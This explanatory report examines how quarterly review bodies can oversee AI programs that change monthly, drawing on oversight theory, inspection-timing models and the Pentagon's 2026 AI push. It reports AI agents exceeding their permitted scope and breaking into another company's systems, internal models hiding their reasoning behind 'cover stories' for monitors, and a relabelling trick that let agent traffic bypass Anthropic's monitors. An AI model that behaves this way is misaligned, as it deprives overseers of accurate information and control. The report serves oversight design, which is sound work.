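# How Infrequent Review Bodies Can Oversee Fast-Changing AI Programs

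## Why senior overseers fall behind AI programs

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence on a large scale usually divide responsibility for it. Managers run the program from day to day, and a review body oversees it without running it. The review body might be a company's board of directors, a committee of legislators, or a steering group of generals or civil servants. Its members are senior people, most of whom have other work, and they meet from time to time to judge how the managers are doing. A review body's cadence is how often it meets or receives reports.

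Suppose a senior review committee meets every three months and oversees a program that changes its AI model every month. In January, the members ask about the current model's error rate and agree that staff may use it to screen benefit claims. Managers then install new models in February, March and April. At the April meeting, the members read a paper that staff finished in late March, so it describes the model that managers have just replaced. The members never review the February model. If it wrongly rejected claims for four weeks, they will learn of it only if somebody noticed and thought it important enough to include in the paper. This can happen without anyone concealing anything. The Pentagon's situation in 2026 is similar, with monthly AI targets and a quarterly committee.

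### How quickly a briefing goes out of date

Monthly replacement is only a slight simplification of the real pattern. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced one flagship model in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra*) and its successor less than three months later (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A program that buys from two or three developers and changes its own tools and uses between their releases can easily reach one significant change a month.

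AI systems' abilities change as new versions are released. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by trying things. Their score depends on how few actions they take compared with a human. The test's makers, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize result quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A quarterly committee that heard "below 1%" at the end of March would have met only once more, in June, before the September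 result made that figure out of date.

That jump probably overstates the general pace, because the foundation builds each version of its test around things that current models do badly, so scores start low and have a lot of room to rise. But expert judgement also went out of date. In the spring, the foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that even the latest reasoning models showed limited ability to cover novel domains. Less than five months later, ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

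Risks also change between releases, sometimes for the better. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and OpenAI reported 0% for GPT-6 Astra. By late November, Mowshowitz complained that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what its user wanted, and he thought it "pretty misaligned". One commentator's opinion is weaker evidence than a test result, and it doesn't show that the newer model would fail the September test. Still, if a committee approved some use in September because of the 0% figure, managers could have replaced the model before the committee met in December.

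### What managers know and overseers do not

Out-of-date briefings matter more because members cannot look things up for themselves. A program's managers know more than its overseers, a gap called an information asymmetry. Political scientists analyse it with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) but cannot watch the agent perfectly, because doing so is impossible or costs too much. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture course at MIT, uses insurance to illustrate two problems that follow. The first is hidden information, as when smokers who sign up for health insurance know things about their own risks that the insurer does not. The second is hidden action, as when a driver becomes reckless after buying a policy and the insurer cannot see how the customer drives.

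In the benefits program, the managers might have test results that the committee has never seen, showing that the model misreads claims written in poor English. This is hidden information, and a better report would fix it. Or the managers might have promised that a caseworker would check every rejection, then let the checks lapse when the backlog grew. A better report would help little here because the managers would be reporting on their own conduct, so somebody has to look at the logs or visit the office.

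Review bodies work under information dependence, meaning that they rely on the people they oversee for the facts they use to judge them. In the mid-1980s, the Senate's intelligence committee accused CIA director William Casey of failing to keep it informed about covert operations in Central America. Casey replied, "If you don't ask the right questions, you won't get the right answers" (quoted in Oleszek, *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function*, 2004). But overseers need knowledge to ask good questions. Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* cites a congressional staffer who said that most oversight consists of asking questions, and argues that members who know the subject ask better ones.

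The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how a board that depends on others for information can be misled without anyone lying. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A second setup, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter, and OpenAI included the 99.9% in its launch announcement. Both scores are correct, but which one matters depends on how the program will run the model. A director who doesn't know about the two setups won't think to ask for the other score.

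In a government AI program, the official who understands the AI model best, and who therefore gives the briefing, may also be the one who most wants the program to go ahead. Magazinnik teaches a political science model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which government cannot match private pay, so it has to reward expertise with discretion over policy. Only officials who care a great deal about the policy (the "zealots") find that reward worth the effort of becoming experts, which implies that neutral competence does not exist. This conclusion seems too strong for an AI company, which can pay its engineers well.

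The information gap is widest for models that outsiders have never used. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to those sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have made public, and these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model within its own organisation before or without releasing it publicly. A legislator who tries the public product learns very little about such a model.

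The sources are unnamed, and employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical, but the companies did not dispute the gap in their replies. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so hurts its own interests.

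According to the article, several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. If they are right, directors are relying on people whose own understanding is out of date. Some sources also said that the most advanced internal models conceal their reasoning, or produce a misleading "cover story" for the staff who monitor it. The standard principal-agent account assumes that the agent knows what it is doing. Here the managers may themselves face hidden action by their own system, in which case they could not fully inform the board even if they were candid.

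### Patrols and alarms

In 1946 the US Congress instructed its committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their charge. No committee can do that literally. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz, is the best-known account of what legislators do instead. It distinguishes "police patrols", in which overseers check regularly or at random whether or not anything seems wrong, from "fire alarms", in which a complaint, a report or an event sets off the check.

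The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives an example of each. The patrol is the annual budget hearing, where members of the appropriations subcommittees question agency heads about performance and plans. The alarm came in 2014, when journalists and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of patients on the waiting lists. The alarm worked in that Congress then investigated and passed a law, but patients had already died.

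McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who rely on alarms are behaving rationally. In Magazinnik's account of the argument, patrols take a lot of work because members or their staff have to read documents, commission studies, make field visits and hold hearings, and much of what they examine will turn out to be in order. To set up alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court and help in organising, and they then do most of the work of watching. Legislators also want to win credit with voters and avoid blame. A patrol may turn up a violation that no constituent cares about, whereas an alarm brings them a problem that somebody already wants solved. So they prefer alarms, and since alarms take them almost no effort, they have no reason to neglect oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies that seem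 to run unsupervised are highly accountable.

The argument about saving time applies fairly well to other review bodies, since a company director with a few days a month for the job has good reason to wait for bad news. But directors don't campaign for office on the problems they uncover, and may prefer that nobody raises any, so the argument about credit applies poorly to them.

Rachel Potter, another political scientist, disputes the argument even for Congress. She objects that agencies do more than respond to their overseers, because they also move first and use procedure to their own advantage. The Affordable Care Act, at more than 2,400 pages, left open whether American women would have to pay for contraception, and the Department of Health and Human Services settled the matter by rule. Managers who choose a new model each month have the same advantage over a quarterly committee, which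 mostly comments on choices they have already made. Ten years after the original article, *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) described scholars as still divided. Some assumed that expert officials would systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounted to giving it up, while others pointed to the amount of oversight and assumed that it was enough.

The more damaging objection for AI is that an alarm needs somebody outside the program who can see the problem. Intelligence agencies are the standard example. Amy Zegart told Farrell in an interview that outside groups help Congress fill gaps in its knowledge in most fields, but secrecy leaves it on its own with intelligence. Oleszek quotes a member of the House committee as saying, "There is nobody else to help." Few such groups exist anyway. Zegart found that only 1,101 of the 25,189 interest groups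 in a 2008 directory, or about 4%, dealt with foreign policy at all, and intelligence attracts weaker support than foreign policy in general.

An unreleased AI model is in much the same position. It has no customers to complain about it and no outside researchers to test it, so the developer's own employees are best placed to raise an alarm. The Axios article was one such alarm, and it depended on a couple of dozen people being willing to talk to a journalist. Public uses are easier to watch, but a claimant whom the February model wrongly turned down may not know that a model was involved, or that hers was one of several hundred similar mistakes.

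Review bodies have tried to make up for this in several ways. Some hire standing staff, full-time employees who follow the program between meetings. Others require reports when certain events occur, so that they don't have to rely on an outsider to raise a concern. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the reports agencies owe to Congress are due every year or half-year, while a specific event or set of conditions triggers others. A tripwire is a measurable condition, which the overseers set in advance, that forces a report, a review or a halt when the program meets it. An incident report is a notice of a defined harmful or dangerous event that the managers must send within a set time. Both get news to the overseers before the next meeting, but they leave the measuring and reporting to the people under review, at least until somebody else checks, so the overseers still depend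 on those people for information.

### Knowing about a problem and being able to stop it

Faster information is of limited use to an oversight body that cannot act on it. Zegart told Farrell that members of the intelligence committees have complained for years that when they try to cut a program they think is ineffective, the agency goes to the appropriations committees and gets the money restored. A company board, by contrast, more often has the legal power to halt a product but doesn't know that it should.

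For oversight, detection delay should be measured from the start of a problem to the moment when the review body can act on it, which may be well after someone on its staff finds out. Suppose the benefits committee hires an analyst, and she spots the wrongful rejections on 10 February. If she can order the managers to return to the January model, the delay ends that day. If only the full committee can give that order, and its rules allow no meeting before April, the rejections can continue until then.

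## What meeting more often can and cannot fix

The benefits committee could meet every month instead of every quarter. This would shorten the detection delay, but not to a third of its current length, because part of the delay does not depend on how often members meet.

### How the delay adds up

Suppose a problem starts at a random moment and the review body meets every T days. Staff close the papers p days before each meeting, so the deadlines for papers also fall T days apart. A problem that starts just before a deadline gets into the papers almost at once, while one that starts just after it has to wait nearly T days for the next set. Every starting date is equally likely, so the average wait is T/2. The members then hear about the problem p days later, at the meeting, and it takes another d days for them to decide and for the managers to act. This gives:

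Average delay = T/2 + p + d

Longest delay = T + p + d

In an invented example, papers close 14 days before each meeting, and deciding and acting take 30 days. A quarterly committee (T = 90) then stops a problem after 45 + 14 + 30 = 89 days on average and 134 days at worst. A monthly committee (T = 30) takes 59 days on average and 74 at worst. Meeting three times as often cuts the average delay by about a third and the longest by a little under half.

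Meeting even more often gains little, because p and d add 44 days even if the committee meets daily. A quarterly committee that closed its papers four days before each meeting and acted within five days after it would have an average delay of 54 days, shorter than the monthly committee's, though its longest delay would be 99 days. Gathering evidence can also take much longer than 14 days. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes "rapid assurance" reviews, which internal auditors carry out at short notice and which still take six to eight weeks. Waiting for one before deciding adds more delay than moving from quarterly to monthly meetings saves on average.

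Suppose the quarterly committee also has an alarm, such as a complaints line or a duty to report incidents, that catches 60% of problems and leads to action within 10 days. The other 40% wait for the regular meeting, so the average delay is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 89, or about 42 days. The longest delay is still 134 days, because some problems the alarm misses will start just after the papers close.

| Arrangement | Average delay (days) | Longest delay (days) |
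|---|---|---|
| Quarterly meetings | 89 | 134 |
| Monthly meetings | 59 | 74 |
| Weekly meetings | 48 | 51 |
| Quarterly meetings and an alarm | 42 | 134 |
| Monthly meetings and an alarm | 30 | 74 |

On these numbers, even an alarm that caught only 38% of problems would give the same average delay as monthly meetings. That supports McCubbins and Schwartz's preference for alarms, but the average doesn't measure how serious the missed problems are. Regular review limits how long those problems can last.

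Even frequent reviews can miss problems that start and end between meetings. Suppose engineers switch off a monitoring tool for 10 days, and reviewers examine only how the program is running on the day of the review. The probability that the tool is off that day is 10/T, where T is the number of days between reviews. This is about 11% for quarterly reviews and 33% for monthly reviews, so even monthly reviews miss about two in three such episodes. If the program keeps complete logs and somebody reads them, quarterly reviews can find all of these episodes, though some will be found months late. For catching short episodes, good records are probably more useful than extra reviews.

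### When every meeting misses the same facts

The formulas assume that a review finds any problem that is there. If each review instead has an independent 50% chance of finding it, the problem survives an average of one review before it is caught, which adds T days to the average delay. The delay then rises to 179 days for the quarterly committee and 89 for the monthly one, so frequent meetings are especially useful when reviewers miss problems at random.

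But the meetings are often not independent chances to catch a problem. If the managers leave the test results on poorly written claims out of January's papers, they will probably leave them out of February's and March's as well. The committee will find nothing new by reviewing the same selection of facts again, so it would not discover the problem any sooner if it met every day.

Managers can leave facts out of a report without knowing it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sent a staff member to work inside the AI developer Anthropic and attack the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic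 so that it bypassed them. If an agent had done this, a monthly report based on those monitors would have left out the same traffic every month, and the managers presenting the report would have believed it was complete.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats getting complete evidence as one of the main obstacles to confident outside review. Someone can disable a safety feature, or carry a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of a data centre on a USB stick, without leaving much for an auditor to notice. The paper suggests paying bounties to whistleblowers and accounting for a company's computing power, which would make an undisclosed model harder to hide. Charnock and colleagues want reviewers to test the systems directly, interview the staff who run them, read the internal records and compare what they find. The benefits committee could do something similar on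 a small scale by having someone outside the program draw 50 rejected claims at random and read them. The members would learn more from this than from two more meetings with the same managers.

### Preparing for a known date

Predictable reviews are also weaker because people can prepare for them. The managers who let the caseworkers' checks lapse could restart the checks two weeks before each meeting and truthfully report that they were taking place.

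Air pollution provides unusually good evidence of this behaviour, because satellites can measure it when the official monitors are off. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared satellite readings from monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. Particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and nearly vanished when its air had recently been good.

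Sites that measured pollution every day showed no gap, and the gap at the other sites disappeared once a monitor was retired. Zou also found that cities were 10% more likely on monitoring days to issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less. This suggests that local governments, which face penalties when a county fails the standard, helped coordinate the reductions. The average gap of 1.6% is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Still, checking every six days, far more often than any board meets, left room for gaming because everybody knew the dates.

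More frequent checks can make evasion easier. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on enforcement against sales of hake, a fish. The researchers varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited, and sent mystery shoppers to see what vendors did. Hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other combination, because frequent, regular visits gave vendors the most chances to learn the schedule. If the same holds for AI programs, a committee that moves from quarterly to monthly reviews should also vary what it checks and when.

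### Fixed or random inspections

Surprise is not always worthwhile, though. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) used a model of a regulator and a firm to work out when it is. The firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but costly effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. The regulator can pay for an inspection, which reveals the firm's current quality to everyone. It cannot impose fines, and it commits in advance to a rule for timing its inspections. It aims to keep the firm making full effort as cheaply as possible, and it may also value the information for its own sake.

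A firm benefits from effort today only if the resulting quality lasts until the next inspection. Just after a scheduled inspection, the next one is a long way off, so the firm has the least reason to try. To keep the firm working through that period, the regulator must shorten the whole interval between inspections, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs as the next date approaches. If an inspection is equally likely at every moment, the incentive never changes, and the regulator can set it exactly as high as necessary.

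The size of the saving follows from the model's condition for effort. Let λ be the rate at which quality changes, r the rate at which the firm discounts future income, k the cost of effort and s the time until the next inspection. The firm makes full effort only if the expected value of e^(−(r+λ)s) is always at least q, where q = k(r+λ)/λ. Scheduled inspections meet this condition if they are no more than ln(1/q)/(r+λ) apart, and random ones meet it if they arrive at an average rate of (r+λ)q/(1−q). One of the paper's examples sets r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.2, so q = 0.22. If the unit of time is a year, the regulator has to schedule an inspection at least every 1.4 years but needs a random one only every 3.2 years on average, which is less than half as many inspections.

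A regulator that mainly wants to learn should use fixed dates. Right after an inspection it already knows the firm's quality, so a random visit the following week would teach it little. It does better to wait until its knowledge is out of date. When both learning and incentives matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy can be a mixture. Firms first get a period with no inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once, and the others face random inspections from then on. The case for fixed dates over random ones is stronger when inspections are cheap. It is weaker when effort is expensive for the firm, or when quality changes very quickly, since a firm can then improve just before a known date and slip back afterwards.

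These results assume that inspections show only the firm's current quality. Economists have also modelled inspections that uncover past conduct, and found that the best timing depends on the kind of work. In their model, an agent runs a project that ends publicly, either in a breakthrough brought about by working or in a breakdown brought about by shirking. The agent earns income for as long as the project lasts and would shirk if nobody checked. If the agent has ever shirked, an inspection reveals it and the overseer ends the project. Each inspection costs the same, so the overseer looks for the cheapest schedule that keeps the agent working.

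Fixed inspection intervals are cheapest if an agent's work speeds up breakthroughs more than it delays breakdowns, and random inspections are cheapest if the reverse is true. If the two effects are equal, both schedules cost the same. An agent fears a future inspection only if the project is likely to last until then. A researcher who shirks postpones the discovery that would end her project, so she expects to be there on the inspection date, and a known, distant date deters her. A guard who neglects a nuclear plant makes an accident more likely, and an accident could end his job before a distant inspection takes place. To deter him, the overseer must always keep some chance of an inspection soon.

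When an inspection can miss past shirking, a second one the next day is unlikely to find what the first missed, so the overseer should space inspections out. Fixed intervals can then be best even for preventing breakdowns, unless neglect makes a breakdown much more likely. But if the agent can remove the evidence of shirking by working hard for a while, a known date lets the agent cram beforehand, and random timing is best again. This is another reason for review bodies to insist on logs that managers cannot alter, since cramming before a review does not change last month's records.

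### Whether the models fit AI safety work

Much of the safety work in an AI program is maintenance. Staff keep monitors running, read alerts and limit what AI agents can access, and they succeed when nothing goes wrong. According to the inspection models, random checks therefore suit this work better. Developing a better test for deceptive behaviour is closer to innovation, and fixed review dates seem fine for such a project.

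But some of the assumptions fit badly. In the breakthrough model, the overseer ends the project after a failed inspection, but few review bodies would close an AI program because caseworkers had skipped some checks. A weaker penalty makes every inspection schedule less effective. The model also assumes that a breakdown is public and ends the project, whereas the February model could wrongly reject claims for weeks before anyone outside noticed. A manager who expects to survive a breakdown has no reason to discount a distant inspection, which removes the model's main argument for random timing (though the worry about cramming remains). In the other model, the firm has something to lose because the regulator publishes its findings. A steering group that keeps its findings confidential can only damage the managers' standing with their superiors.

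Both models treat oversight as a problem of motivation, which is probably the more important mismatch. AI managers may be working hard and still not know what a new AI model will do, and a surprise visit cannot reveal what they have not found out. The committee then needs to learn, which favours a planned review with enough time for testing, ideally held when the new model arrives rather than on a fixed date. Charnock and colleagues list possible triggers for a review, including a large gain in ability, wider access to tools, changes to monitoring and the failure of a safety control, though the developer would have to report many of these itself.

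Random checks also require the overseer to commit to making them. Once managers have behaved well because they feared a visit, the overseer is tempted to skip it to save effort, and managers who expect this will stop fearing visits. An overseer who cannot commit may therefore gain nothing from random timing. A committee of busy people is likely to have this problem. It could have staff draw the dates by lot and report at each meeting whether they carried out every check.

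The meetings would stay on fixed dates, since nobody can summon a dozen senior people at random times. Surprise visits by staff also have practical limits at an AI developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that the company may need time to vet the visitors, prepare secure laptops and arrange supervision, and may have to pause a large training run. They would use unannounced checks to supplement scheduled ones, and regard both as stopgaps until reviewers can work inside the company continuously. Checking a sample of benefit decisions without warning is much easier, because it needs only access to the files.

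### What frequent review costs

Each review takes time from the people under review. *Acquisition Reform* (2015), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that 24 Pentagon weapons programs needed more than two years on average to complete the information requirements for their latest milestone decision. The documents took 5,600 staff days per program, roughly a dozen people working full time for two years. Acquisition officials considered only about half of the requirements to be of high value. In some instances, the review process could involve up to 56 organisations at eight levels. A milestone decision is a much bigger event than a quarterly meeting, so multiplying these figures by the number of meetings would overstate the work involved. But they show how much work can build up when many offices can each request a document that none of them has to write.

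Gomez and colleagues warn that quarterly audits would take AI companies' staff away from safety and engineering work to sit through interviews, find documents and track corrections, and they cite the risk of "assurance fatigue". Audits this frequent are rarely documented even in high-risk industries. They suggest reserving quarterly audits for the areas that change fastest. Findings about a model's abilities and safeguards go out of date quickly, while findings about access controls and logging last longer. Findings about who may approve a release last longest, so an annual audit may be enough for them. For the benefits program, this would mean testing each new model when it arrives and reviewing the approval rules once a year.

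The plan for what to review can also go out of date. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people using its model for cyberattacks were still closely directing operations. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Gomez and colleagues use the case to argue that auditors should revise their priorities during the year. Professional guidance recommends reviewing the risk assessment behind the plan at least quarterly. This takes far less work than repeating every audit, and a committee could do it in part of one meeting.

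Members' time is limited too. Suppose they can spend 24 hours a year on the program, and each meeting loses one hour to minutes, budgets and other routine business. Meeting four times a year leaves 20 hours for questions about the AI, in five-hour sessions, while meeting twelve times leaves 12 hours, in one-hour sessions. An hour is enough to hear a presentation, but probably not to disagree with it, ask for the data and discuss the answer. If members have only a 50% chance of finding a given problem in each shorter session, the monthly committee's average delay rises to 89 days, the same as for a quarterly committee that finds everything.

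Frequent meetings may also draw overseers into running the program. When members come every month, managers have an incentive to bring them the difficult choices, such as which model to install or how many rejections a caseworker should check, because the committee will find it harder to criticise a decision it has approved. A committee that chose the February model in January, for example, would find it awkward to ask in April why that model rejected so many valid claims. Gomez and colleagues see a similar danger for internal auditors, whose independence suffers if they audit controls they recently helped design.

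## The Pentagon in 2026: monthly AI targets and a quarterly committee

In December 2025, Congress ordered the US Department of Defense to form a committee of its most senior officials to prepare for AI systems more advanced than any in existence. Three weeks later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to adopt AI much faster and to report its progress every month. Several officials are responsible for both jobs.

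### Thirty days to deploy a new model

Hegseth gave his order in a memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that the department could not work with models that were months or years old. He told its AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. (The office was then the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It has since become the Super Intelligence Office.)

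Thirty days is a short time for testing. A "rapid assurance" review of the kind Gomez and colleagues describe would finish roughly two to four weeks after the deadline, even if it began on the day of release. Vendors could help by giving the department early access.

The memorandum also started seven "pace-setting projects". In one, Swarm Forge, elite combat units and technology developers try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Each project has a single leader, who must demonstrate progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to choose at least three more projects to follow the first seven. The AI office ranks the additional projects by speed and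 impact and reports on them monthly to the same two officials.

Hegseth told the under secretary to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. The instruction appears in a passage about removing "blockers" in areas such as data sharing, security approvals, testing, certification and hiring. Some requirements are probably worth waiving, as GAO's 2015 findings on weapons paperwork suggest. But the department's responsible AI guidance is not in statute either, so the board could waive it too under the memorandum's wording.

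The monthly reports on the seven projects are to focus on how quickly teams deploy AI and complete each operational cycle. Hegseth also asked for measures of use and of "mission impact", and said that these would be the main basis for future funding. In the unclassified text, he does not ask for a count of errors, incidents or near misses. Mission impact might reflect some failures, because a tool that often misidentifies vehicles should do little for the mission, but the measures of speed and use would not. The February model in the benefits program would have scored well on speed and use, since managers installed it promptly and staff used it on every claim.

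### A committee for systems that do not exist yet

Congress set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in Section 1535 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy (U.S. Congress, 2025). The committee has thirteen named members. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs, and the others are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the head of the AI office. The Secretary can add representatives of other organisations.

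Congress gave the committee until 31 January 2027 to produce its findings. It must forecast how AI might reach artificial general intelligence, assess what adversaries are likely to do with AI, and analyse how advanced AI would affect commanders. It must also write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and a strategy with safeguards to ensure humans can override them. The Deputy Secretary then reports the findings to the congressional defence committees and publishes the unclassified part. The committee must meet at least once every three months and ceases to exist on 31 December 2027.

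These duties do not include reviewing each new model as it arrives. But under the department's 30-day target, future systems can quickly become current ones. A model more advanced than anything available in December 2025 could reach users before the committee had met more than once or twice. Suppose the committee meets on 30 June and 30 September, and a vendor releases such a model on 1 July. If the AI office meets its target, staff will have used the model for two months before the committee can discuss it.

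The section does not give the committee power to approve or stop a deployment. This matters less than it would for most review bodies, because the Deputy Secretary is the department's second-ranking official and has plenty of authority outside the meetings. But the committee lacks time and help. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, note in *The NDAA* that the section provides no dedicated staff or budget. Depending on when the committee started, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The three researchers worry that busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and put off the difficult disagreements.

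They also see how it could succeed. Pentagon programs compete fiercely for leaders' attention, and a deadline from Congress could force leaders to plan for advanced AI, which they would otherwise neglect. The department has used similar committees to make progress on software and autonomous systems.

Congress required the department to create the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues reported that, as of 30 June, no public material showed whether the department had met the deadline or the members had held a meeting. The department does not have to announce either, so the lack of public information isn't evidence that it missed the deadline, but outsiders cannot check even the minimum that Congress required.

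At least one senator, Jim Banks, asked about the department's plans for the committee. In a letter of 3 March, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.–China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he requested a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested six subjects for the committee to study. All six concern China, including how to detect secret Chinese AI development and whether AI could rapidly speed up AI research and give one country a lasting lead. These are reasonable subjects, but studying them would not show Congress how the Pentagon's own models were performing.

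### Who sees the monthly reports

Under the memorandum, two of the committee's thirteen named members receive the monthly reports, and a third, the head of the AI office, helps produce them. Hegseth did not make the other ten recipients, though they include the deputy chiefs of the services whose troops will use the systems. They may learn much of the same information from their own staff, but the Deputy Secretary could easily send them the reports every month so they would know what had changed since the last meeting.

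Better distribution would not make the committee independent. The under secretary for research and engineering supervises the AI office, hears its monthly reports, is responsible for the board that waives rules, and also sits on the committee that is supposed to write the policy on risk. The AI office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the under secretary, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike most overseers, some committee members should know a great deal about the work, but they are also responsible for the speed of the program they are judging.

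The remaining overseer, Congress, is the furthest from the program and receives none of the monthly reports under the memorandum. Hegseth also did not tell the Barrier Removal Board to notify Congress of its waivers. Basumallik and colleagues explain that another provision of the same defence act requires the department to write to the defence committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected length. They want Congress to require a further notice whenever the department extends such a waiver. Legislators could apply the same rule to the board, at least for waivers that affect testing or monitoring. A monthly list of these would probably fit on a page or two.

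### Model assessments that are due in 2028

Congress addressed current systems separately in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), which told the department to create a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The head of the AI office leads the team, and its members come from offices across the department that buy or manage technology. The team must set performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and rules for approving uses, with assessment levels based on each use's risk. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

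| Date | Deploying AI | Reviewing AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders monthly reports and the 30-day target | |
| 1 April 2026 | | Steering committee due to exist |
| 1 June 2026 | | Assessment team due to exist |
| 9 July 2026 | Users due to demonstrate the seven projects | |
| 3 October 2026 | Review of how to buy new models faster due | |
| 31 January 2027 | | Steering committee's findings due in Congress |
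| 1 June 2027 | | Assessment framework due |
| 31 December 2027 | | Steering committee ends |
| 1 January 2028 | | Assessments of major systems due |

The review dates are poorly coordinated. The steering committee must report its policy on evaluating advanced AI four months before the assessment framework is due. It then dissolves one day before the assessments are due, so if the department takes all the time allowed, the committee will never discuss the complete results.

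The deadlines are also long for a field in which developers release new leading models many times a year. A vendor that brought out a flagship model every three months, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026, would release about eight between the passage of the act and the deadline for the assessments. Basumallik and colleagues accept, however, that the team's work is difficult and that Congress sometimes sets deadlines that are too short. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave Hegseth 120 days to review procurement so that the department could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That review was due eight months before the framework, and Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how officials would coordinate the two.

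An assessment could also go out of date as soon as a vendor updates the model inside the system. Congress requires the framework to include time periods for validating models, so the team could make every approval expire when the model changes, with a short test for minor updates and a full one for new uses. It can also accept assessments by other agencies, which would save time. If a test took longer than 30 days, it would conflict with Hegseth's target. The head of the AI office, who is responsible for the target and leads the assessment team, would have to choose between finishing the test and meeting the target.

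Some systems may escape assessment. A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions, and systems still in research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful AI might be available to only a few people. A planning tool that 40 officers use to choose targets would have too few users to count, while an office assistant with 500 users could count if a failure in the connected system would do serious harm.

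The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each stage of this work. These briefings are more useful than a single report at the end, and Basumallik and colleagues recommend them for future laws. However, a missed deadline does not trigger a briefing, because the 30 days start only when a stage is complete. Congress would learn more if the briefings were due on the original dates whether or not the work was finished.

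### A council that stopped meeting

The Pentagon already had a group for coordinating its work on AI safety, the Responsible AI Working Council, and the council's record is a reason to doubt that the new committee will keep to its timetable. Responsible AI is the department's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. According to GAO, a 2022 plan divided this work into 64 "lines of effort". The AI office provides guidance, and the services and agencies carry out most of the work. The council was supposed to help them solve problems together.

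The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials told GAO's auditors that the division that organises the meetings had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that during the gap, officials at four parts of the department ran into problems that collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the audit, adds that Air Force officials building their own governance system had trouble learning what others were doing.

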